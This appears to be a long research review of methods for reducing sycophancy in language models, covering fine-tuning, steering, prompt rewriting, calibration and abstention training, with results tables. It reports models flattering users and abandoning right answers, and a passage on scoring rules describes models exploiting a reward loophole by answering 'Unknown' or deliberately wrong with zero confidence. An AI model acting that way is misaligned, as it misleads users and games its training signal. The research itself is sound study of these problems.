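Wei, Huang and colleagues developed an early and influential method in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into claims that were either true or false, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, an invented professor agreed or disagreed with the claim at random, and the model had to give the right answer regardless. The professor's opinion carried no information about the right answer, so the model could do well only by ignoring it.

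The researchers fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models for 1,000 steps on a mix of these prompts and ordinary instruction data. Training the smallest model took about 20 minutes on 64 chips. On questions with no right answer, such as political ones, the models then repeated the user's opinion 4.7–10.0% less often. The effect on false sums was much larger. Before the training, the models nearly always rejected claims such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when no user endorsed them, but tended to accept them when a user did. Afterwards, all but the smallest model rejected almost every false sum, whether or not a user endorsed it.

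Those models already rejected the sums when no user opinion was given, so better arithmetic can't explain the gain. They may still have become surer of their answers. Wei and colleagues counted answers but did not report log-odds, so their results can't rule this out. According to Papadatos and Freedman, sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on survey questions about language research but did not fall on the philosophy and politics questions. The training prompts also asked about claims in linguistics, so the models may have learned to ignore opinions mainly in prompts that resembled the training ones.

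#### Why the recipe needs known facts

Wei and colleagues removed from the training data every claim that a model got wrong when no opinion was attached. If a model doesn't know whether a claim is true, the right answer seems to match the attached opinion at random, so the model can't learn that truth is independent of opinion and may learn to guess instead.

Wei and colleagues' results support this reasoning. With the filter, the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM rejected nearly all the false sums that a user endorsed, but without it the model behaved erratically. The 8-billion-parameter model always accepted the false sums, with or without the filter. They suspect that lucky guesses let many claims this smaller model didn't know through the filter and into its training set. A developer who wants to train away learned agreement therefore first needs to find out what the model knows.

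#### Later examples and better teachers

Later researchers also varied the pressure while holding the right response fixed. Consistency training teaches a model to answer a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would answer the same prompt without the cue. Gupta and colleagues took their misleading cues from work on this method by Chua and colleagues (2025). The method directly targets the effect of pressure, but if the model's original answer was wrong, the model will learn to keep it. Chen, Gao and colleagues used 300 examples for a narrower purpose, teaching models to refuse requests that contradicted the models' knowledge. This reduced compliance with false drug requests.

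The choice of teacher models may matter more than the subject of the examples. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels on Olmo 3's preference data, the model almost stopped capitulating, but it also lost much of its accuracy on the test. A gentler option would be to measure how often candidate teachers give way and avoid pairing a preferred teacher that often does with a rejected one that rarely does. Results from their 15 student models suggest that this would lower the flip rate, but its effect on the push is unknown.

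Developers could also curate the SFT data, since capitulation often appears at that stage. Yang and colleagues' activation scores indicate which datasets might be causing it, but a developer would have to retrain without those datasets to check. Friendly writing in the data may also contribute. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who report that training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. If warmth is partly responsible, removing only the examples in which an assistant abandons a correct answer would not be enough.

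### What makes a narrower target possible

Retraining a whole model on new examples can damage other abilities, so some researchers try to change only the parts that produce agreement. This works only if those parts are separate from the ones that handle facts, politeness and justified agreement. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons and may need different fixes. For example, one may seek approval while the other avoids conflict.

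Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for such a separation in Qwen3-30B. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model answered correctly without pressure, and had a user state either the right answer or a wrong one. They compared agreement with wrong claims, agreement with right claims and praise for the user. For each behaviour, they derived a direction from the difference in average activations, as Yang and colleagues did for agreement with opinions.

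A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the directions changed between layers. In layers 2 to 10, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. Praise had a largely separate direction throughout. Because the two agreement directions are so similar in the early layers, a developer who suppressed agreement there would also suppress it when the user was right.

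The model could distinguish the two kinds of agreement because it knew the answers. If it had never learned about a drug interaction, it would presumably have no internal sign that the user's claim was wrong. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues could detect no trace of the correct entity in models when they made confident errors. A direction for sycophantic agreement is therefore a target for treating learned agreement, but probably not missing knowledge.

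Vennemeyer and colleagues steered the model with these directions to test whether they affect behaviour. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model accept many more wrong claims, while its agreement with right claims and its praise hardly changed. The pattern was similar in two smaller models. But the unsteered model almost never accepted a wrong claim in this test, so the main experiment could only increase sycophancy. The results are good evidence that the behaviours are separable, but they show little about how much steering can reduce them.

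Genadi and colleagues found limited overlap between the direction associated with abandoning a right answer and the directions that earlier researchers had linked to truthfulness. They conclude that factual accuracy and resistance to pressure depend on related but distinct mechanisms, so making a model more accurate may not make it yield less.

#### Where the right answer loses out

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, traced the conflict layer by layer in released Llama and Qwen models. They used the logit lens, which estimates the answer a model would give if it stopped at a certain layer. Without a user's opinion, Llama 3.1 8B began to favour the right answer in its middle and later layers. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the model turned towards that answer instead at about layer 19 of 32.

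In the researchers' measurements, the right answer never gained a strong lead once the user had stated an opinion. The opinion seems to have kept the model from using its knowledge rather than reversing a decision already made, although the researchers describe the effect as overriding learned knowledge. For a developer, this suggests intervening around the middle layers, before the suggested answer takes the lead.

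Wang and colleagues also replaced Llama's activation at layer 32, the last layer, with the activation from the same question without an opinion, and sycophancy fell by 36%. But an activation so close to the output largely determines the answer, so the replacement may have done little more than copy the answer from the other prompt. It is also unclear whether training for approval created the pattern, because every model they tested followed wrong opinions at least 46.6% of the time, including Pythia and OPT, which had no preference training.

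### Retraining or steering a few components

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* how a developer could retrain only the parts of a model that respond to an objection. The problem was severe in the models they tested, which are now old. Llama-2-13B Chat, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions and switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 81.11%.

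To find the relevant attention heads, the researchers used two nearly identical messages, one saying "I don't think that is true, are you sure?" and the other "I do think that is true, are you sure?" They ran the model on the first message but replaced the output of one head with its output from the second. If this made an apology less likely and "Yes, I'm sure" more likely, that head had contributed to the apology. Only about 4% of heads had a noticeable effect. When the researchers disabled these heads one after another, the apology rate fell from 100% to 18%.

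They then fine-tuned only those heads and froze everything else, including the feed-forward blocks, where models are thought to store much of their factual knowledge. This "pinpoint tuning" reduced sycophancy about as well as ordinary fine-tuning or better. It also left abilities such as arithmetic and programming nearly intact, while ordinary fine-tuning weakened them.

This method suits learned agreement fairly well, because it changes how the model handles an objection and leaves the model's knowledge mostly intact. The search for heads also comes close to measuring a push, since it compares the model's preferences under two opposite messages. But the tests of the finished model counted apologies and changed answers instead. Those two measures also differ from each other, as the gap between 99.92% and 81.11% shows.

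#### How much steering recovers

Steering does not require retraining. Genadi and colleagues found that it worked best when applied to a small set of attention heads in the middle layers. Gupta and colleagues describe its benefits and drawbacks most fully, although they steered all layers at once.

As a model answered new questions, the researchers subtracted from its activations a multiple of the direction associated with following a misleading cue. For each model, they chose the strength that recovered the largest number of answers lost to the cue while preserving at least 90% of the answers that had survived it. Subtracting a random direction at the same strength recovered less than 5% of the lost answers.

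The last column below is a rough estimate of the overall benefit on prompts with misleading cues. It combines the recovery and preservation rates with each model's original flip rate, and assumes that the averages hold across all the cues.

| Released model | Lost answers recovered | Surviving answers preserved | Estimated net gain in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |
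| Olmo 2 7B | 15.7% | 92.8% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.6% | 97.7% | 3.1 points |
| Mistral 7B | 13.2% | 90.4% | 1.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 96.4% | 1.6 points |

Qwen had the best recovery rate but the smallest net gain, because it had resisted most cues to begin with and steering made some of those answers wrong. Steering also caused errors on prompts without a cue, where the models kept only 94–98% of the answers they had previously got right. If one prompt in ten contained a misleading cue, the losses on the other nine would outweigh the gains in all five models. Gupta and colleagues suggest steering only when a detector finds a cue, which would avoid much of these losses if the detector were reliable.

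Each kind of cue also had its own direction. In Llama, at a different strength, the direction for a given cue recovered 29.2% of the answers lost to it, while directions for other cues recovered 21.9% on average. So a developer can't assume that one direction will work against every kind of pressure. The experiments covered single-letter answers. In a small trial where models reasoned before answering, the direction had a much weaker effect.

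Gupta and colleagues therefore showed that steering lowers the flip rate a little. They also found that it lowers the probability of the suggested answer by up to 42 percentage points. This is a closer measure of the push, but without knowing how steering changed the model's neutral preference, the drop could also reflect a general shift between answers.

### Changing what the model reads

The easiest remedies change only the prompt. Dubois and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, proposed turning a user's claim into a question before the model answers it. For example, "I'm convinced these drugs are safe together" becomes "Are these drugs safe together?"

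The researchers first wrote 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, along with matching statements of varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them, and two of these models scored the responses for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults on a scale from 0 to 15. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements produced more, especially when the user wrote "I am convinced".

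The researchers then compared ways of handling the statements. When a separate model rewrote the statement as a question and passed on only that question, the odds of a higher sycophancy score fell by a factor of about 5.4. When the answering model did the rewriting itself, they fell by a factor of 2.6. Telling the model to respond "without being sycophantic" reduced them by a factor of only 1.9. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped even less, although Wang and colleagues had found that models follow first-person claims more often than third-person ones.

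When a separate model rewrites the message, the answering model never sees the user's opinion, so the opinion can't push its answer. The answering model remains as easy to sway as before if an opinion gets through. Dubois and colleagues did not measure push or flip rate, because their questions had no right answers, and they note that someone still needs to check whether rewriting preserves factual accuracy. Rewriting can also remove real evidence, such as a user's statement that a pharmacist approved the combination, or lead the model to debate a user who wants comfort.

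#### Asking the model to imagine the opposite claim

Bhalla and Gligorić left the user's opinion in the prompt and asked the model to reason about it. They used ten worked examples to show the model how to consider what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, then what it would say if it ignored the user, and then choose an answer. They tested this on 500 contested yes-or-no questions, using their measure of how much more often a model gives an answer when the wording favours it.

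A plain instruction not to be sycophantic gave mixed results and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. The worked examples were far more effective. Without them, when users worded their opinions strongly, Claude Opus 4.6 was about 25 times as likely to say yes if the user leaned towards yes as if the user leaned towards no. With them, the ratio fell to about 1.05. Even with the examples, Gemma 3 4B still followed strong opinions somewhat, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict users, did so more.

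This measure reflects the effect of the push more directly than a simple flip rate does, but the reasoning could have lowered it by making answers firmer. The ordinary prompts allowed only a one-word answer, so some of the improvement may also come from letting the model reason at all. In a follow-up test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to factual evidence for or against a claim, which makes it less likely that the examples had just taught it to ignore the prompt.

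Both prompt methods address claims a user makes before the model answers. They are less obviously suited to capitulation, because "Are you sure?" is already a question and contains no claim to reword or reverse.

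## Which remedies suit missing knowledge?

When an assistant lacks knowledge, its developer can try to add the missing knowledge or get the assistant to report accurately how likely its answers are to be right. Calibration achieves only the second. Suppose the assistant is right 60% of the time on questions like the one about the two drugs. If it were perfectly calibrated, it would report 60% confidence in its answers to these questions, but 40% of them would still be wrong.

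Accurate reporting still helps. A user who learns that a warning is only 60% likely to be right has a reason to ask a pharmacist, and if the assistant later changes its answer, the change looks less like flattery. For some questions, reporting is also the only remedy. When Sicilia and colleagues gave models suggestions that were always wrong, Llama 3.1 8B lost 16 points of accuracy on factual questions and 45 points on predicting how an unfinished conversation would end. More pretraining text can't settle such predictions, because the outcome depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

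### Rescaling confidence after training

The simplest method leaves the model alone and corrects its probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling, when there are two possible answers, divides the log-odds of every answer by the same number. The developer chooses that number using questions with known answers. Suppose the assistant's answers at 95% confidence turn out to be right only about 81% of the time. Dividing by 2 fixes this and also changes every other confidence level:

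| Confidence before | Log-odds | Log-odds divided by 2 | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

Rescaling leaves the same answer in the lead in every row, so it can't correct any errors. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) add in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that the method needs labelled questions for each task. It can also do little on open questions, where Huang and colleagues found that post-trained models were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

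A correction can also fail on new material. In *CATTO*, Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026) applied temperature scaling to a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. When they trained and tested the model on the same task, scaling reduced the error by at most 1.6 points. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on five others, scaling raised the error on four of them. But they apparently sampled answers in the cross-dataset tests and took the most likely answer in the other tests, so rescaling alone may not explain the result.

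Sahoo used a more flexible correction called matrix scaling, which calculates each option's new score from the old probabilities of all four options and so can change which one ranks highest. After being fitted on 200 questions, it raised accuracy on 800 others by 1.5 to 3.0 points. The models had not learned anything about the subjects, so the correction may have removed a bias such as choosing one answer letter too often.

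### Allowing for the user's suggestion

A correction fitted on ordinary questions can mislead once a user has suggested an answer, because the model may give that answer a high probability only because the user mentioned it. Sicilia and colleagues designed a method called SyRoUP for this case. It extends Platt scaling, which turns any confidence signal Z, such as the log-probability of the answer, into a probability of being right:

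log-odds of being right = αZ + β

A developer can fit α and β on fewer than 100 questions with known answers. SyRoUP adds two terms that depend on what the user did:

log-odds of being right = αZ + β + γ₁ + γ₂Z

γ₁ and γ₂ depend on whether the user made no suggestion, made one without stating confidence, claimed to be about 20% sure, or claimed to be about 80% sure. Suppose α is 1, β is 0 and the signal is 2. Without a suggestion, the log-odds are 2, so the answer has an 88% chance of being right. If γ₁ is −1 and γ₂ is −0.5 after a confident suggestion, the log-odds for the same signal are 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the chance is 50%.

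Sicilia and colleagues scored the estimates by how much of the variation in correctness they explained. On factual questions, SyRoUP raised this share from 6.5% to 7.3% when every suggestion was wrong, and from 2.0% to 13.1% when every suggestion was right. On conversation forecasts, SyRoUP helped when the users' stated confidence matched how often they were right. When it didn't match, all the estimates were nearly useless, and SyRoUP was sometimes slightly worse than ordinary Platt scaling.

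The researchers refitted SyRoUP for each mix of right and wrong suggestions, so a developer would need to know how reliable the users are. A correction fitted on pharmacists could give patients false reassurance. SyRoUP also changes only the reported confidence. An assistant that has approved the dangerous combination still approves it, but the user would see that the approval is no more likely to be right than wrong. The assistant's explanation is unlikely to reveal this, since only 1.5% of the explanations that Sicilia and colleagues examined mentioned the user's suggestion.

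### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also train the model itself to state its confidence accurately, but ordinary reward models make this harder. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attached a random confidence score to responses, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Given two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when people had rejected the response.

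One of their remedies trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence after good responses and low confidence after bad ones. The other keeps the reward model and changes the reward calculation:

new reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the response without its confidence statement, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A response that claims 90% confidence gains 0.8 if it scores one point above average and loses 0.8 if it scores one point below.

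With this calculation, Llama 3 8B's calibration error on commonsense questions fell from 0.17 to 0.05. The method helped least on school mathematics answered without written reasoning, where the model got about nine in ten problems wrong. Its calibration error there fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

The formula has two weaknesses. It uses the reward model's score in place of the truth, so if the reward model scores agreement highly, confident agreement earns a bonus. The bonus is also proportional to s − 0.5, so a model gets the most reward by stating complete confidence when its expected score is above average and no confidence when it is below average, never an intermediate value such as 60%.

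#### Why a proper scoring rule makes honesty pay

A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. The Brier score is the usual example. It penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is:

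p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's stated confidence, q, doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.24 for saying 60%, 0.33 for saying 90%, and 0.40 for claiming certainty. The difference between confidence and outcome has to be squared, because without the square the expected penalty would be 0.48 for saying 60% and only 0.40 for claiming certainty, which would reward exaggeration.

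The Brier score alone has an obvious loophole, because a model can give an answer it knows to be wrong, state zero confidence and receive no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding one point for a right answer. An honest model then expects:

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This increases with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance. But doubling the Brier penalty changes the expected reward to p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On those questions, the model would earn more reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

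Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models do find this loophole. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions with source paragraphs, after removing two sources at random. A model trained only to be right answered 63% of the easiest questions and 21% of the hardest correctly. With the doubled penalty, accuracy was 53% and 10%. The ordinary penalty hardly changed accuracy. When they rewarded calibration alone, accuracy dropped almost to zero, and some of these models just answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

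Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a similar version of HotpotQA with their combined reward. They compared it with a model trained only for correctness and with the base model:

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
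| Trained for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Honest reporting barely reduced accuracy, but confidence was still off by an average of 21 points on tasks unlike the training data. A low calibration error also doesn't show that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that said "62%" after every answer would have almost no calibration error on HotpotQA, but its confidence wouldn't help a user identify the wrong answers. The trained model did only moderately better, giving a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward by also using the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

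### Limiting the damage from preference training

Other researchers try to prevent or undo the overconfidence that post-training adds. Parikh and colleagues add a second term to DPO's objective. At each token, it compares the model's confidence c with a target z, which is higher the further the right token leads its strongest rival:

loss = z(1 − c) + (1 − z)c

In Qwen3 4B, this reduced calibration error by 2.2 to 7.6 points compared with DPO alone. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points on any dataset and rose by 3.2 on one. Calibration error was still between 15% and 26%, possibly because the added term is not a proper scoring rule. For a fixed target, the loss is linear in the confidence c, so any target above one half pushes confidence towards 1 instead of towards the target.

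*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tunes the model for calibration after preference training. In the comparison by Parikh and colleagues, this method took 18 to 39 times as much computation as DPO and left slightly larger errors.

Hu and colleagues mix the weights of the released model with those of its base model, which is usually much better calibrated. This requires no further training. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy and calibration come from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic benchmark, and the safety score comes from ToxiGen, a test of toxic output where higher scores are better.

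| Share of released model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Instructions followed | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19% | 43 |
| 50% | 44.1% | 0.27 | 48% | 43 |
| 90% | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76% | 58 |
| 100% | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77% | 86 |

The half-and-half model was more accurate than either parent and had half the released model's calibration error, but it followed far fewer instructions and was no safer than the base model. Mixing in only 10% base weights removed most of the safety gained in post-training and still left calibration error at 0.43. I would therefore treat merging as evidence that post-training hides uncertainty the base model could express, not as a remedy for an assistant that advises patients. Merging may also narrow the lead of the model's answer over the alternatives, making it easier for a user to overturn.

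### When to answer and when to abstain

Stated confidence leaves the decision to the user. A developer may prefer the assistant to decline when it is too unsure, and for that the training or test has to make declining worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues, who blame much guessing on scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know", propose to state a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, it should expect this score from answering:

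p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score exactly when the model's confidence p is greater than the target t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3, and 0.9 means 9. An assistant that is 80% sure about the two drugs would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at a target of 0.75 and should answer. At 0.9 it would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should abstain.

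Several school and university entrance examinations have used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues add the target to the text of every question, so that one model can in principle be best at every target. If the target isn't stated, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does can each suit some purpose, and their ranking depends on a penalty that neither could take into account.

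This scheme and the proper scoring rule are closely related. Suppose a model states a confidence of c, and we treat this as a decision to answer at every target below c and abstain at every target above it. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of the scores over all targets, the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. This holds for any positive weights that keep the sum finite. With a weight of 2(1 − t) for each target t, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

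#### Training one model to follow any target

An earlier method for teaching this behaviour, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a random target in each training prompt and applied the matching penalty, but the model behaved much the same at every target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a detail of the training algorithm, GRPO.

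GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and the other four abstain. If a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0, the normalized rewards are −1 and +1. If a wrong answer scores −9 instead, the normalized rewards are still −1 and +1, because the division removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. Most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so the model rarely received any signal about the size of the penalty.

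The solution, called RLEC, skips the division. Without it, large penalties dominate training, so the researchers multiply all the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raise b from 0 to 1. At a target of 0.9, this shrinks the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0.1 and the penalty for a wrong one from 9 to 0.9. Because both are multiplied by the same positive number, answering still has a positive expected reward in the same cases.

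They trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge. When they raised the target from 0.1 to 0.9, the model abstained on about 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough picture of the cost:

| Target in the prompt | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
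|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 55% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 41% | 10% |

For every 100 questions, the higher target prevented about 16 wrong answers, but also about 14 right ones. That could be worthwhile for questions about drug interactions but not for a pub quiz. The model also reached only 81%, well short of its 90% target. The threshold works only if the model accurately estimates its chance of being right, and an error it makes consistently about a drug could pass any threshold.

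Abstaining should reduce capitulation, because an assistant that has declined to answer has no answer to drop. But the user can still reply, "I think they're safe together," and an unsure assistant might then defer to that claim. None of the eight benchmarks includes users who do this, so we can't tell from the results how often the assistant would defer.

### Why teaching new facts can teach guessing

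None of these methods gives the model the missing fact. Two studies from 2024 showed how fine-tuning can backfire, though training on questions and answers about rare drugs seems the most direct way to supply that fact. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues checked which facts a model already knew, then varied the share of unknown facts in its fine-tuning data. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it made more errors on other questions, including some it could answer before.

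Kang, Wallace and colleagues offered an explanation in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A training example teaches a way of responding as well as a fact. If a model knows nothing about a drug and the example gives a firm answer, the easiest general lesson is to give firm, plausible answers about unfamiliar drugs. In their experiments, models' responses to unfamiliar questions resembled the answers in the unfamiliar training examples. Models learned to say "I don't know" when those examples used that answer.

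Before training a model to ignore users' opinions, Wei and colleagues removed claims it didn't know, for similar reasons. Later training for abstention makes this sorting less necessary. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question itself, and if it can only guess, its guesses mostly lose points while "I don't know" does not. The right response therefore depends on what that model knows, whereas a fixed set of written answers is the same for every model. A small amount of fine-tuning can still do harm. Damani and colleagues gave one model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before reinforcement learning on mathematics. It became their best-calibrated model, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped considerably, possibly because it had forgotten some of what it knew.

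### Adding knowledge

To help a model know more, a developer can change the pretraining data, continue pretraining on a narrower subject, or let the model look things up. The best choice depends on the kind of gap. The table applies the earlier classification of gaps to the drug example, and its entries are inferences from how each gap arises.

| Kind of gap | What would add the knowledge | What would probably not help |
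|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | More text about the pair, or a reference to consult | Rescaling confidence |
| Conflicting sources | Giving more weight to reliable sources | More text from the same sources |
| Outdated fact | A current reference, or many new documents | A few new pages among many old ones |
| Repeated error | Correcting or removing the mistaken pages | Repeating the existing data |
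| Missing skill | Practice at the calculation, or a calculator | More statements of the relevant facts |

Changing the pretraining data addresses the cause of missing knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues showed that removing relevant documents lowered accuracy, so adding them should raise it. If a developer can't find more documents, reweighting can show the model the existing ones more often. But this leaves less training time for other subjects, and repeating a page that contains a mistake reinforces the mistake. Both methods help only with gaps the developer knows about, and both require repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage of training.

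Continued pretraining is cheaper because it starts from an existing model and trains it on, say, pharmacology journals. But *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* showed that it works least well for facts about rare entities, where it is most needed. Developers also have to repeat the post-training if they start from a base model, or risk damaging the model's behaviour as an assistant if they start from a released one.

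Retrieval avoids much of this by searching a reference source and putting the relevant passage in the prompt. The fact then needs to appear only once in the source, and an editor can correct it without retraining the model. Kandpal and colleagues also found that retrieval made accuracy depend less on how many relevant documents the pretraining data contained. The HotpotQA experiments by Tan, Lin and colleagues suggest how much a passage can improve accuracy. Their 3-billion-parameter model, trained only to be right, answered 66% of questions correctly with all the sources in the prompt. In the version with missing sources, it answered 21% of the hardest questions correctly, often having to rely on what it had learned in training.

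Retrieval works only if text in the prompt can change a model's answer, which also means that users can mislead it. When Sicilia and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x22B suggestions that were always right, its accuracy on factual questions rose by 30 points, while suggestions that were always wrong lowered it by 7. A model trained to ignore every claim would avoid the errors but also lose the gains. For retrieval to work when a user disagrees, the model has to give the retrieved source, such as a pharmacology reference, more weight than the user's insistence.

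#### Would a better-informed model yield less?

Added knowledge should help by increasing the lead that an objection has to overcome. Suppose the assistant favours "dangerous" by 0.4 in log-odds, and a retrieved passage adds 4. An objection with a push of 2.6 would then leave "dangerous" ahead by 1.8. Without the passage, the same objection would put "safe" ahead by 2.2. The calculation assumes that the push stays the same and that the passage still adds 4 after the user disputes it. Neither is certain, since a user might say that the passage is out of date.

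The experiments on adding knowledge don't test this prediction. Gekhman, Kang, Kandpal and their colleagues measured whether models answered questions correctly, not whether they kept their answers when a user objected. Du and colleagues came closer by finding a link between frequency and steadier answers in Pythia, but they compared different entities in a finished model and did not add text about any of them. Well-known places differ from obscure ones in more than frequency, so the comparison doesn't show how much steadier the assistant would become if a developer taught it about one more drug.

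## What happens when the remedy does not fit the cause?

A developer who misjudges why a model yields can make three mistakes: calibrating a model that has learned to agree, penalising agreement in a model that lacks knowledge, or adding knowledge to a model that yields even when it knows the answer. Researchers have repeatedly measured the damage from penalising agreement, but the case against the other two mistakes rests mostly on argument.

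### Calibrating a model that has learned to agree

De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident could make it yield more, because an objection would have a smaller lead to overcome. Suppose the assistant gives "dangerous" a probability of 99%, a lead of 4.6 in log-odds, and a user's objection reduces that lead by 2.6. The assistant still favors "dangerous". If calibration training lowers the initial probability to 91%, the lead is only 2.3, and the same objection overturns the answer. Ordinary tests of accuracy and calibration would miss this change because they don't include objections from users.

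The risk of extra flips depends on the method. Temperature scaling after training divides the push and the lead by the same number, so it causes no extra flips. Training would cause them only if it narrowed the lead more than it weakened the push, and De Marez and colleagues leave open whether existing methods do this. Losing some of the protection would also do no harm, because a large lead shields wrong answers from correction too, as Yao and colleagues point out.

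Calibration could also miss the problem, as Sahoo's experiment with rewarded agreement suggests. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions, each paired with a wrong answer. A response earned 1 point for agreeing with that answer, lost 1 for disagreeing and earned 0.2 for doing neither, with up to 0.5 extra for words such as "definitely". For comparison, Sahoo fine-tuned another copy on the correct answers. The original model and both trained copies then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in five subjects, with no user opinion in the prompt.

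| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error (95% interval) | Calibration error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.6% | 0.097 (0.075–0.126) | 0.060 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 (0.081–0.130) | 0.037 |
| Rewarded for agreeing | 54.9% | 0.103 (0.082–0.135) | 0.042 |

The differences before rescaling could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38 against the original model and 0.41 against the other fine-tuned copy). Sahoo estimates that detecting an effect this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions, a stronger training signal, or both.

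Rescaling did not close the gap of 0.005 between the two fine-tuned versions. Sahoo interprets this as lasting damage from the reward, but the evidence is weak because the gap was about as large before rescaling, Sahoo reports no significance test for the gap after rescaling, and the original model still had the largest error. When Sahoo varied the number of questions used to fit the correction, the version rewarded for agreeing did worse at six of seven sizes, but all seven drew on the same 1,000 questions.

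Whatever the cause of that gap, rescaling a model's probabilities on ordinary questions tells us nothing about what it does when a user objects.

### Penalising agreement in a model that lacks knowledge

If a model's first answer was wrong, training it to resist users can make it defend the error. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) measured this with staged dialogues about trivia. One version of each model learned only to resist wrong suggestions, while a balanced version also learned to accept right ones. Each cell below gives results for the original model, the resist-only version, and the balanced version.

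| Model | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25% / 65% / 53% | 66% / 22% / 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% / 55% / 62% | 59% / 19% / 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% / 51% / 80% | 62% / 14% / 69% |

The resistant 70B model would have looked like a success on a test that measured only lost accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 points after it was asked "Are you sure?", compared with 33 points for the original. But its accuracy started at 44% instead of 73%, because in some training runs the model had learned to refuse to answer.

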